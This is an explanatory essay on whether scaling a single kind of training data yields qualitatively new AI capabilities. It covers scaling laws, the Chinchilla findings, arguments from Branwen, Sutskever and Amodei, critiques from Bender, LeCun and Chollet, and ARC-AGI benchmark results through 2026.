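# Whether scaling data of one kind can yield qualitatively new capabilities

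## Training data, scaling laws and what counts as a new capability

Modern AI systems get most of their abilities from data rather than from rules written by programmers. Developers have found that the same learning method usually does better with more data and computing power, and sometimes does things that smaller versions of the system could not do at all. The best-known examples are language models, which learn from text. Programs that learn Go or chess by playing against themselves are another example. Nobody has settled whether the pattern holds for every kind of data. More video footage, protein sequences or driving logs might give a system new abilities or only improve the ones it already has.

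A "kind of data" here means data from one source and in one format, such as web text, games of Go or recordings of robot arms. If more data of a kind already in use is enough to produce qualitatively new capabilities, forecasters can extrapolate from present trends. Otherwise, each new capability may have to wait until someone collects a new kind of data.

### Models, training and loss

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of them or more. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) describe training as a loop that sets these numbers. The model starts with random parameters. In each pass through the loop, it makes a prediction about a training example, a formula measures the error, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

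In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given "the cat jumped on the", the model assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of possible next tokens, and the right answer is the one that comes next in the text. Developers can use so much of the internet because no human has to label it.

The score, called the loss, measures how badly a model predicts data it was not trained on, so lower is better. For language models, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large body of text. If the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, its loss on that token is 0.69. The loss is 2.30 for a probability of one tenth and zero for a probability of one.

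*The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, roughly describes how a language model's output changes as its loss falls, measured in bits per character of English. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning the frequencies of letters and spaces lowers it to about 5, and learning spelling and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4, though the output is still gibberish. Near 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense, and between 1 and 2 they sound human for a few lines at a time. People predicting the next character score about 0.7. These stages are illustrative, not measured. A model that always chooses correctly between "he" and "she" has a loss less than 0.02 bits per character lower than one that guesses. A tiny fall in loss late in training may therefore bring what a reader would call understanding, even though much larger early falls bring very little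 that a reader would value.

### The power law

Loss falls with data in a regular way, which researchers describe with a formula of this form:

L(D) = E + (D_c / D)^α

Here D is the amount of training data, the exponent α sets how steeply the loss falls as D grows, and D_c is a constant that researchers fit to their experiments. E is the irreducible loss, which remains because text is partly unpredictable. No amount of training will reveal, for example, what name a novelist will choose for a character. The rest is the reducible loss. A formula of this kind is called a scaling law, whether it relates loss to data, model size or computation.

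Multiplying the data by ten multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−α, whatever the starting amount, so α determines how much additional data helps. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues measured α in four fields by training models on successively larger slices of a dataset, each about twice the size of the one before. The exponents mostly fell between 0.07 and 0.35. Ten times as much data leaves 85% of the reducible loss when α is 0.07 and 45% when it is 0.35. Halving the reducible loss takes about 20,000 times as much data at 0.07 and about 7 times as much at 0.35.

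| Task | Exponent | Loss left after ten times the data | Data needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 86% | about 40,000 times |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 81% | about 1,600 times |
| Translating German into English | 0.128 | 74% | about 225 times |
| Recognising speech | 0.30 | 50% | about 10 times |
| Classifying photographs | 0.35 | 45% | about 7 times |

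The percentages apply to the whole measured loss, because Hestness and colleagues never saw their curves flatten and did not subtract a floor. They also scored different tasks in different ways, which affects the exponent. For the same image models, it was 0.31 when they counted wrong first guesses and 0.49 when they allowed five guesses. The more relevant result for the question of new capabilities is that two quite different designs of word-predicting network had almost exactly the same exponent. A better design lowered the whole curve without making it steeper, which suggests that the steepness depends largely on the task and its data.

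The scaling law did not hold for the smallest training sets. With fewer than about 25 photographs per category, the image models did no better than random guessing among a thousand categories.

Most of these exponents are small, and for text they are very small. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the influence of scaling laws to the fact that the same line holds over many orders of magnitude, rather than to the size of the exponents. A developer can train a few cheap models, fit the line, and know roughly what loss an expensive one will reach.

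### Separating data from model size and computation

A chart on which performance rises with data seldom shows the effect of data alone. Small models eventually stop benefiting from more data. In the speech experiments of Hestness and colleagues, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours, while larger networks kept improving. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found the same for text in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Loss fell predictably as long as model size and data grew together, but returns diminished when either was held fixed. More data also requires more computation. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so doubling the text doubles the computation even if the model stays the same size.

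Researchers disagreed for a while about how to divide a growing computing budget between model size and data. For ten times the computation, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the data. Developers followed this advice and trained several of the large models of 2020 and 2021 on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of model size. Then Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on a little over a fifth as much data, using a similar amount of computation.

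Their formula has a separate term for each resource:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, and β is now the data exponent. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original fit had stopped too early. It re-estimated the floor at 1.82 and the data exponent at 0.37, and confirmed the rule of equal proportions. The much lower exponent that Kaplan and colleagues reported for text, 0.095, came from a curve with no floor, so the two are not directly comparable. For Chinchilla's model size and amount of training data, the corrected formula predicts a loss of 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor, about 0.08 comes from the limited size of the model and about 0.08 from the limited data. Ten times the text would remove more than half of the data term and reduce the total loss by 2%.

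Whether a 2% difference in loss matters depends on how much ability changes with it. The same formula gives Gopher a loss of about 2.00, less than 0.03 above Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

To credit a gain to data, an experimenter has to hold other factors fixed, such as model size and computation. For their data curve, Kaplan and colleagues trained one network design on subsets of a single collection of web pages, and stopped each run when its loss ceased to fall. That fixes model size but not computation, since larger subsets allow longer runs. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) made a cleaner comparison, between fresh and recycled text, in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. They trained small models on a fixed collection, then extended the training by repeating or paraphrasing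 it. In their formula, each recycled token counts as a fraction of a fresh one, between zero and one. The fraction shrank as recycling went on, and the total value of the recycled text levelled off, at a lower ceiling for larger models. Computation can therefore replace new data only up to a point, and whatever fresh text adds beyond that point is a gain from data in the strict sense. However, the largest of these models had 600 million parameters, and the experiment mostly measured loss and did not look for new abilities.

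### The weak and strong scaling hypotheses

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate two claims that people often conflate. The weak scaling hypothesis is that loss falls predictably with scale, and the strong one is that new abilities appear as loss falls. (The labels are not standard. *The Scaling Hypothesis* uses "weak" for the belief that researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece.) The idea connecting the two claims is that a model cannot predict unseen text from memory alone, so it must compress its training data into something more like the rules that make up abilities.

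The weak hypothesis is easy to test. It would be false if loss left the scaling curve and flattened out while developers went on adding data and computation. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think the hypothesis is uninteresting on its own. Nobody would much care about errors in next-word prediction if reducing them did not also bring abilities, and the curve does not imply that it will. Kaplan and colleagues made this point themselves, remarking that the smooth growth of an economy does not reveal the particular inventions behind it.

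Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that the strong hypothesis cannot be falsified. In the usual account, an emergent ability appears sharply and unpredictably, so the hypothesis doesn't specify which ability will appear or at what scale. If a model ten times larger does nothing new, a defender can reply that the ability needs a model a hundred times larger, or that another ability did appear but nobody tested for it. Branwen acknowledges this unpredictability in an essay, answering "I don't know" to the question of what a further 30% fall in loss would bring.

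They also complain about measurement. Psychologists trust intelligence tests partly because people's scores on different reasoning tasks are correlated, and no one has shown the same for language models. Even a prediction with a specific date, such as that next year's model will understand what other people believe, would have no agreed test. They recommend that developers register exact predictions in advance and score them with several metrics, because a poorly chosen metric can make a gradual gain look sudden.

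The argument succeeds against the bare hypothesis that some new ability will appear at some larger scale, since no run of failures can refute it. But evidence can still move the debate, because one clear case would confirm the hypothesis and refute the opposing claim that more data of one kind never yields anything new. Defenders of the hypothesis can also specify the ability and the scale. They could predict, for example, that ten times as many recordings of robot arms will produce a robot that folds garments it has never seen, which is as testable as any loss curve. The field lacks a theory that would generate such predictions. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers can forecast the final loss of a large run, but existing theory often fails to specify in advance when a network will generalise.

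### Three senses of "new"

Part of the trouble lies in the word "new", which can mean at least three things.

An ability can count as new if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines emergent abilities this way. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites the example of three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Researchers dispute how sudden such gains are. The comparison is between models of different sizes, so it is not by itself evidence about the effect of data. The definition also includes abilities that the training data already demonstrates, such as addition, since the web is full of sums.

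An ability may instead go beyond the training data, meaning that the data contain no examples of it. A model trained only on sums of three-digit numbers would show such an ability if it correctly added twenty-digit numbers. This is harder to establish because it requires knowing what the training data contain, and hardly anyone knows that for web text. Abilities can also go beyond the data to different degrees. The data may omit some of the 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a model that correctly adds an omitted pair has done more than a lookup table could, but much less than a model that extends the method to longer numbers.

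An ability may also carry over to a different kind of data, which researchers call transfer. If a model trained only on text could then learn to steer a robot arm from fewer recordings than an untrained model needs, its training on text would have helped it learn movement. Kaplan and colleagues observed a very mild form of transfer. As their models trained on web pages improved on web pages, they improved in step on books and Wikipedia, with a roughly constant penalty. But books and web pages are both mostly prose, so this would hardly count as a new capability.

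Krakauer and colleagues would set a stricter standard, reserving the word "emergence" for cases in which the network both succeeds at a task and forms new, more compact internal representations. Applying that standard requires looking inside the network, but most of the evidence about scaling data consists of test scores, which can be sorted only by the three senses above. The sorting matters because an ability can be new in one sense and not in another. For example, a Go program that comes to beat every human player has gained an ability that less play did not give it, but it may still be useless for anything except Go.

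### Where one kind of data ends

The phrase "one kind of data" is also imprecise. Kaplan and colleagues used WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million documents and about 16 billion words, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had approved of. Web text on this scale contains computer code, chess games in notation, worked arithmetic and descriptions of how things fall and break. A language model that plays chess has therefore probably read many chess games. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that even the line between natural language and formal languages such as code is not clear-cut. Ten million games of Go are a more uniform dataset, because every game uses the same board and rules.

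Enlarging a dataset can mean adding more of the same mixture or changing the mixture as well. Hestness and colleagues shuffled their datasets before taking subsets of different sizes, so the subsets had the same mixture and differed only in amount. Crawling ten times more of the web adds text, but it also adds subjects, languages and formats that were barely present in the smaller crawl. If the resulting model can write working programs and its predecessor could not, the cause may be the total quantity of text, or the larger crawl may finally have included enough code. To tell which, an experimenter has to vary either the amount or the mixture while holding the other fixed.

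## The view that more data of the same kind is enough

Some researchers think developers can get new abilities mostly by keeping the same simple training objective and adding more data, with a larger network to absorb it. On this view, nobody has to build arithmetic or reasoning into a language model, because both help predict text, and a model that keeps getting better at predicting text will end up with both. Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* is the best-known written version of this argument. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, made much the same case in talks and interviews in 2023.

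### The prediction argument

On this view, a model learns spelling and grammar early, and its remaining errors are mostly about the subject matter. In one of Branwen's examples, a model that has learned English but nothing about freezers sometimes predicts that ice cream put in one will "melt", and more practice at grammar won't fix that. The physics, motives and arithmetic of the world people write about leave patterns in text that grammar rules don't capture. To keep lowering its loss, a model needs some internal stand-in for whatever produced those patterns. Branwen concludes that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction".

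Training could arrive at addition by small steps, because every partial rule lowers the loss. Suppose a model has to continue the text "347 + 586 =" and has learned only that the answer has three digits. If it spreads its probability evenly over the 900 three-digit numbers, its loss on the whole answer is 6.8 (the negative logarithm of 1/900). Learning that a 7 and a 6 in the last column always give a final 3 leaves 90 candidates and lowers the loss to 4.5. Learning that 3 plus 5 in the first column gives 8 or 9, depending on the carry, leaves 20 candidates and lowers the loss to 3.0. A model that carries correctly can put nearly all its probability on 933, which brings its loss close to zero.

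A network can also lower its loss by memorising answers, and the amount of data affects whether it does. Branwen guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of individual sums in the space that a general method for addition takes up. When the training text contains few sums, memorising them therefore takes less space, and he says training tends to find that solution first. But a large enough collection of text contains too many sums to store. The general method then becomes the most compact way to predict them all, and Branwen thinks the change may be abrupt. He sees the same pattern in video games, where programs trained on hundreds of levels learn those levels one by one and get worse at others, while programs trained on thousands begin to manage levels they have never seen. If he is right, more examples of the same kind can lead a network to learn a general method instead of memorising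 answers.

Sutskever made the point with a detective novel in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA (transcribed in Thompson, 2023, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*). On the last page, the detective has gathered everyone in a room and is about to name the criminal. To predict the next word, the name, well, a model has to have kept track of the clues. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the same month that a model can predict tokens well only if it has grasped "the underlying reality" that produced them.

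Sutskever also put the argument in terms of compression, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*. A model that gives a passage probability p can be used to store it in about −log₂ p bits, so a lower loss means a smaller file. Past a certain point, the file shrinks further only if the model has found regularities that are not visible on the surface. Sutskever's early evidence was an OpenAI network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Researchers found a single unit in the network that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, although nobody had trained it to do so.

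Sutskever told Huang that enough text could make up for some missing senses. Models trained only on text could rank red as closer to orange than to blue. He compared the relation between text and images to an exchange rate, since things that are hard to learn from a few billion words may become easier with trillions.

His boldest claim, made to Patel, was that a model trained on ordinary people's writing could surpass them by working out how a person with much greater insight would behave. The prediction argument gives less support to this claim, because training corrects a model's guesses against existing text, and nothing in the training data would correct a bad guess about a hypothetical person.

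### GPT-2 and GPT-3

This view was first based on evidence from two OpenAI language models. One was GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues explained why such a model might learn tasks it was not specifically trained to do. A translation exercise can be written as a string of text containing an instruction, an English sentence and the same sentence in French. Predicting the whole string includes predicting the French sentence, so a model that predicted all text perfectly would also translate perfectly. Such strings occur naturally on the web, for instance when a journalist quotes a politician in French and adds a translation.

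In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI expected performance on tasks like translation to rise with more computation and data, because such tasks are a subset of predicting text in general. GPT-2 itself translated poorly. Its developers had tried to keep only English pages, and about 10 megabytes of French slipped through, some 500 times less than researchers in the field normally used. On BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with human translations, GPT-2 scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual word list. From French into English it scored 11.5, while the best system that had also learned without translated sentence pairs scored 33.5. OpenAI also acknowledged that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

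A year later, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, the largest of which was GPT-3. All eight had nearly the same design as GPT-2, and each learned from 300 billion tokens drawn from the same mixture of web pages, books and Wikipedia. For each test, the researchers described the task in the input, usually with some worked examples, and did not update the model's weights. Learning a task from examples in the input is called in-context learning. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) described this behaviour as "mostly absent" in GPT-2.

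The arithmetic results are the most often cited. With worked examples in the input, GPT-3 correctly answered every two-digit addition, 80% of three-digit additions and 94% of three-digit subtractions. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got about half of two-digit additions and subtractions right and less than 10% of every other kind of problem, including 8% of three-digit additions. GPT-3's accuracy fell to about 25% on four-digit problems and 10% on five-digit ones, and it got 29% of two-digit multiplications right.

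To check whether GPT-3 had simply memorised the sums, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit additions, in two common ways of writing them, and found 17. For subtraction they found 2 out of 2,000. The search would have missed a sum laid out in a table or a column. The wrong answers are also evidence against memorisation, because GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1. A model that had learned the rules for each column but not yet the rule that connects them would make this mistake, unlike a model recalling memorised answers.

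For translation, GPT-3 saw 64 translated pairs in its input. The dedicated systems in the table had trained on large collections of translated sentences.

| Language | Into English: GPT-3 | Into English: dedicated system | From English: GPT-3 | From English: dedicated system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 39.2 | 35.0 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| German | 40.6 | 40.2 | 29.7 | 41.2 |
| Romanian | 39.5 | 39.9 | 21.0 | 38.5 |

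GPT-3 matched the dedicated systems when translating into English, though Brown and colleagues suspected that there were better French and German systems than the ones they had found. It was far behind when translating from English into other languages. Its training text was 93% English by word count, and it wrote English much better than other languages.

Brown and colleagues also made up tasks that were unlikely to appear in any training text. In one, the model had to recover a word with a random punctuation mark or space between its letters. GPT-3 succeeded 8% of the time from an instruction alone and 67% after 100 examples, so it seems to have picked up the task from its input. None of the eight models could read a word spelled backwards. GPT-3 also did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, which most people would find easier than unscrambling.

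These experiments are weaker evidence about data than their reputation suggests. The eight models all trained on the same amount of the same text, so they differ because of model size and the computation that comes with it. From GPT-2 to GPT-3 the amount of text grew, but the model also became over 100 times larger and the mixture of text changed. OpenAI filtered foreign languages out of GPT-2's data but not GPT-3's, where they made up 7% of the words, so some of the improvement in French must come from having more French in the training data. Defenders of this view can fairly answer that size and data work together, since a small model stops benefiting from extra text. The comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-3 is therefore good evidence for scaling everything at once, but it doesn't show how much the extra text contributed.

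### The Bitter Lesson

People who favour scale also cite the history of AI. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, describes a pattern that recurred several times over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a more general method overtakes theirs by using far more computation. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Programs that combined search with self-play succeeded at Go 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

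Sutton advises building in only general methods for discovering things and leaving out what people have already discovered. The prediction objective fits this advice well because it contains no linguistics or arithmetic. But his essay is about computation, and he recommends two methods, search and learning. He never claims that one kind of data is enough, and self-play, one of his main examples, generates its own data. A reader could accept the whole essay and still think that text is the wrong thing to learn from, and Sutton himself has become a critic of language models.

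### Who holds the view in 2026

Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and is now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that he still held the hypothesis he had set out in a 2017 document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". The document lists the things that matter as raw computation, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and numerical stability in the calculations, but not clever new techniques. In the same interview, he said he was confident that models amounting to "a country of geniuses" in a data centre could arrive in one to two years, a forecast that Fortune (2026) also reported.

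This claim is looser than the one about predicting text. Amodei counts next-word prediction as one objective that scales and reinforcement learning as another, and he thinks gains from reinforcement learning follow the same regular pattern as gains from pretraining. Patel objected that pretraining had well-known public trends over many orders of magnitude, whereas nobody had published a comparable law for reinforcement learning. Amodei also wants the data to be broad, not just plentiful. So someone who thinks new abilities come from variety could agree with much of his list but would disagree with him about how much breadth contributes.

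Others apply the prediction argument to video and robots. Nando de Freitas (2026), in *Understanding as compressed representation*, agrees with Sutskever that next-token prediction forces a model to form compact representations of hidden structure and that "understanding" is the right word for this. He extends the argument to models that predict the next sensor reading. The reasoning is that camera images and joint positions depend on how objects move, so a model that predicts them well needs some equivalent of mechanics. Sutskever had already answered with a plain "yes" when Huang asked whether a model could learn the physics of the world, including how an arm connects to a shoulder, by watching videos.

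Sutskever thought robotics was held back by a shortage of data, and did not suggest that robots needed a different principle of learning. He told Patel in 2023 that OpenAI gave up robotics because even a hundred robots would have been a giant operation and would not have produced much data. To succeed, he said, a company would have to build thousands or even hundreds of thousands of robots, put them to slightly useful work, train on the recordings, and repeat.

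### From lower loss to an actual ability

If every step of the prediction argument is right, a model that can add or follow a murder plot would have a lower loss than one that cannot. But the argument does not show that training will find such a model, or how much data that would take.

The detective novel illustrates the difficulty. A model that guesses evenly among six suspects has a loss of 1.79 on the culprit's name, and a model that is 95% sure of the right one has a loss of 0.05. Averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens, the improvement is less than 0.00002, under a thousandth of the small gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla. Tracking motives would presumably help predict many other words in the book, so the full benefit is larger. Even so, training can also reduce the loss through countless other small improvements, many of them easier to learn. A model could also guess the culprit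 better than chance by learning that it is seldom the first suspect, or by remembering a review that gave away the ending.

Supporters knew about this gap. Radford and colleagues wrote that the open problem was whether they could, in practice, train a model to the ideal their argument assumed. In a simplified setting, they found that large models learned several tasks from prediction alone, but much more slowly than models trained on the tasks directly. Branwen goes further in a passage headed "Reasons for doubt", writing that training might require more text than exists, or that the model might keep absorbing facts forever without learning anything more abstract. He compares the argument to proofs that some algorithm can solve any problem given a computer bigger than the universe, and says that the argument alone never convinced him.

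Branwen had expected the scaling curves to start bending by about 100 billion parameters. With GPT-3, however, Brown and colleagues found that the earlier trend in loss continued over two more orders of magnitude of computation, with only a slight departure, if any. New abilities came with the lower loss, as OpenAI had loosely predicted in 2019. Two years later, Branwen wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that "the curves have not bent". Supporters cannot prove that training will produce the next ability. Their main reply is that it has produced new abilities before, often when other researchers expected progress to stop.

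A LessWrong post titled *larger language models may disappoint you* objects that this argument rests on one comparison. Enthusiasts expect the next model to be meaningfully smarter because GPT-3 was meaningfully smarter than GPT-2. Perfect prediction would require intelligence, but that doesn't tell us when a model might get close enough. Branwen's figures illustrate the problem. He estimates that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, but his calculation uses bits for one model and natural logarithms for the other. In natural logarithms, the loss fell by a quarter, from about 2.30 to 1.73, on somewhat different text. On the same curve, another thousandfold increase in computation would reduce it to 1.24, a fall of 28%. That would be a proportionally slightly bigger step than the one that brought three-digit addition, but Branwen could not name any ability it would bring.

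There is now much more evidence, which answers part of the objection, but it is also harder to interpret. ChatGPT combined pretraining with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the model's answers steer further training. Sutskever told Huang that this second stage teaches the model how to behave and adds no new knowledge, which would mean that its abilities still come from prediction. GPT-4, however, learned from images as well as text. Sutskever recalled, with some hesitation over the numbers, that on a high-school mathematics contest whose problems often include diagrams, it solved about 20% with text alone and 40% when it could also see the pictures. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he describes 2020 to 2025 as an "age of scaling" that is giving way to a new age of research.

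## The view that data of one kind has a ceiling

Critics of scaling give four reasons to expect that more data of one kind will stop producing new abilities. Text may leave out what people learn through their eyes and bodies. Networks may only fill the gaps between their training examples. A system that copies people may have no way to find out when those people are wrong. Developers may also run out of text. People often treat these arguments as one, but different evidence bears on each, and a person can accept one and reject the rest.

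### What text leaves out

*Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, makes the best-known case that text lacks something essential. They imagine two English speakers living alone on separate islands, who send each other messages over an underwater cable. An octopus skilled at statistics taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it eventually learns to predict what one of them would reply to the other, so it cuts the cable and takes that person's place. The octopus manages small talk well. Then the remaining islander invents a catapult for coconuts, sends instructions for building one and asks how it works. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is and can only send back something vaguely encouraging. It also can't help when a bear appears and the islander asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller conclude that meaning connects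 words to something outside language, and that a learner who sees only the words cannot recover the connection.

This is an argument about meaning in principle, so it's hard to say which tasks it rules out. Bender and Koller did give one example. GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals", and they argued that such problems were beyond any model trained purely on text. GPT-3 could do such sums that same year. The best reply to the octopus argument is that the octopus has read too little. A few telegrams contain almost no information about catapults, whereas the web is full of building plans, physics lessons and accounts of bear attacks, and what people write in them depends on how wood, rope and bears behave.

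In *AI and the Limits of Language* (2022), the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave a version that this reply does not refute. They accepted that models learn a good deal from text, but argued that people leave out most of what their readers already know from experience, such as what it is like to lift a box or walk through a crowd. They concluded that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence, however long it trained.

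LeCun also argues from the quantity of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10^14 bytes of visual data. The largest language models are trained on about the same amount of text, which would take a person many thousands of years to read.

A dataset's size in bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from it, though. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of the information in three datasets was structure that a network could learn rather than unpredictable detail. In a collection of small photographs, over 99% was unpredictable detail, such as the exact values of pixels. Web text had the most learnable structure, followed by chess games. The paper also points out that pretraining on text has helped with robot control, theorem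 proving and forecasting, while pretraining on images or video has not usually helped as broadly.

LeCun's answer is that most pixel detail is not worth predicting, so his own designs predict an abstract summary of what comes next in a video instead. Consistent with this, Finzi and colleagues estimated considerably more learnable structure in images after converting them into a smaller vocabulary of visual tokens. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, which trains models on video and other sensor data to predict how a situation will change. In 2026 he still regards language models as a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence.

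The argument is strongest for skills that nobody writes down, such as judging how hard to pull on a snagged zip. It is weak as a claim about text in general, because its defenders have repeatedly said that models trained on text could not do things that such models later did.

### Skill bought with data

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, which is roughly the difficulty of what it learned divided by the built-in knowledge and experience it needed. He does not attribute the ceiling to a lack of sensory input.

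On this view, a neural network fits a smooth surface through its training examples and does well on anything that lies between them. More data fills more of the gaps, so test scores rise, but the network gets no better at tasks unlike any of its examples. Chollet would therefore expect better scores on familiar kinds of test, so they aren't evidence against his view.

He designed a test that could. In the puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule and requires only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) uses the same format with harder rules. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small video games. ARC Prize (2026), the foundation that runs the tests, explained at the launch that players get no instructions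 or stated goal, and have to work out how to play and what to aim for by playing. The score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people needed the first time they played.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | Best contest entry | 55.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 87.5% |
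| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | about 4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Best contest entry | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Best contest entry | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Frontier models | below 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, or 99.9% when it kept its reasoning |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3%, or 100% when it kept its reasoning |

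The contest results come from ARC Prize (2024), *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Faisal also reported that Claude Fable 5.2 leads ARC-AGI-3 under the standard conditions, with 81.2%.

Chollet was right about pretraining. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, developers greatly increased the scale of training, but scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose by just five percentage points. In March 2026, the newest models still did poorly on it if they had to answer without first reasoning at length. Scores jumped with o3, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI had also trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles, so its training covered the format but not the rules in the test.

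Results on ARC-AGI-3 contradict the wider claim that systems built on language models cannot pick up an unfamiliar task from a little experience. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems learned to finish the games, but Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It invented a compact notation for each game and used it to record objects, rules and plans. In a separate trial where it could also write and run code, Astra wrote a pathfinding program for a maze with guards, added the rules of combat, modelled the patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. This behaviour is hard to describe as filling gaps between remembered examples.

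Sceptics point to the gap between Astra's two scores. A harness is the software that shows a model the state of the game and carries out its moves. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The harness used for the 99.9% score also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the higher score to the harness. But preserving a model's reasoning gives it no information about the games, and the people in the comparison also remembered their reasoning between moves. The model matters too, as a comparison with GPT-5.6 shows. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the same kind of change for that model, which had scored about 13% on the public games. Triple that score is still far below Astra's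 99.9%.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, used a more elaborate harness that had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against the moves so far and plan with it. GPT-5.6 reached 95% on the public games this way, with no change to its weights. So in July, when its official score was under 8%, it could evidently already do most of what learning a new game requires. However, the researchers had supplied the method of inquiry, and finding one is part of what the test is supposed to measure. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Chollet holds that ordinary people manage without special handholding, so a truly general system should too. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 81% under standard conditions is a better answer to that objection than GPT-5.6's 95% with the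 harness.

Chollet can still appeal to his definition of intelligence, because ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system takes inside a game but not the trillions of words it read beforehand, which are part of "experience" in his ratio. A person has read far less but has a brain shaped by evolution, and nobody knows how to compare the two on one scale. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not regard it as general intelligence. It is preparing a fourth version of the benchmark, for early 2027, about inventing new ideas.

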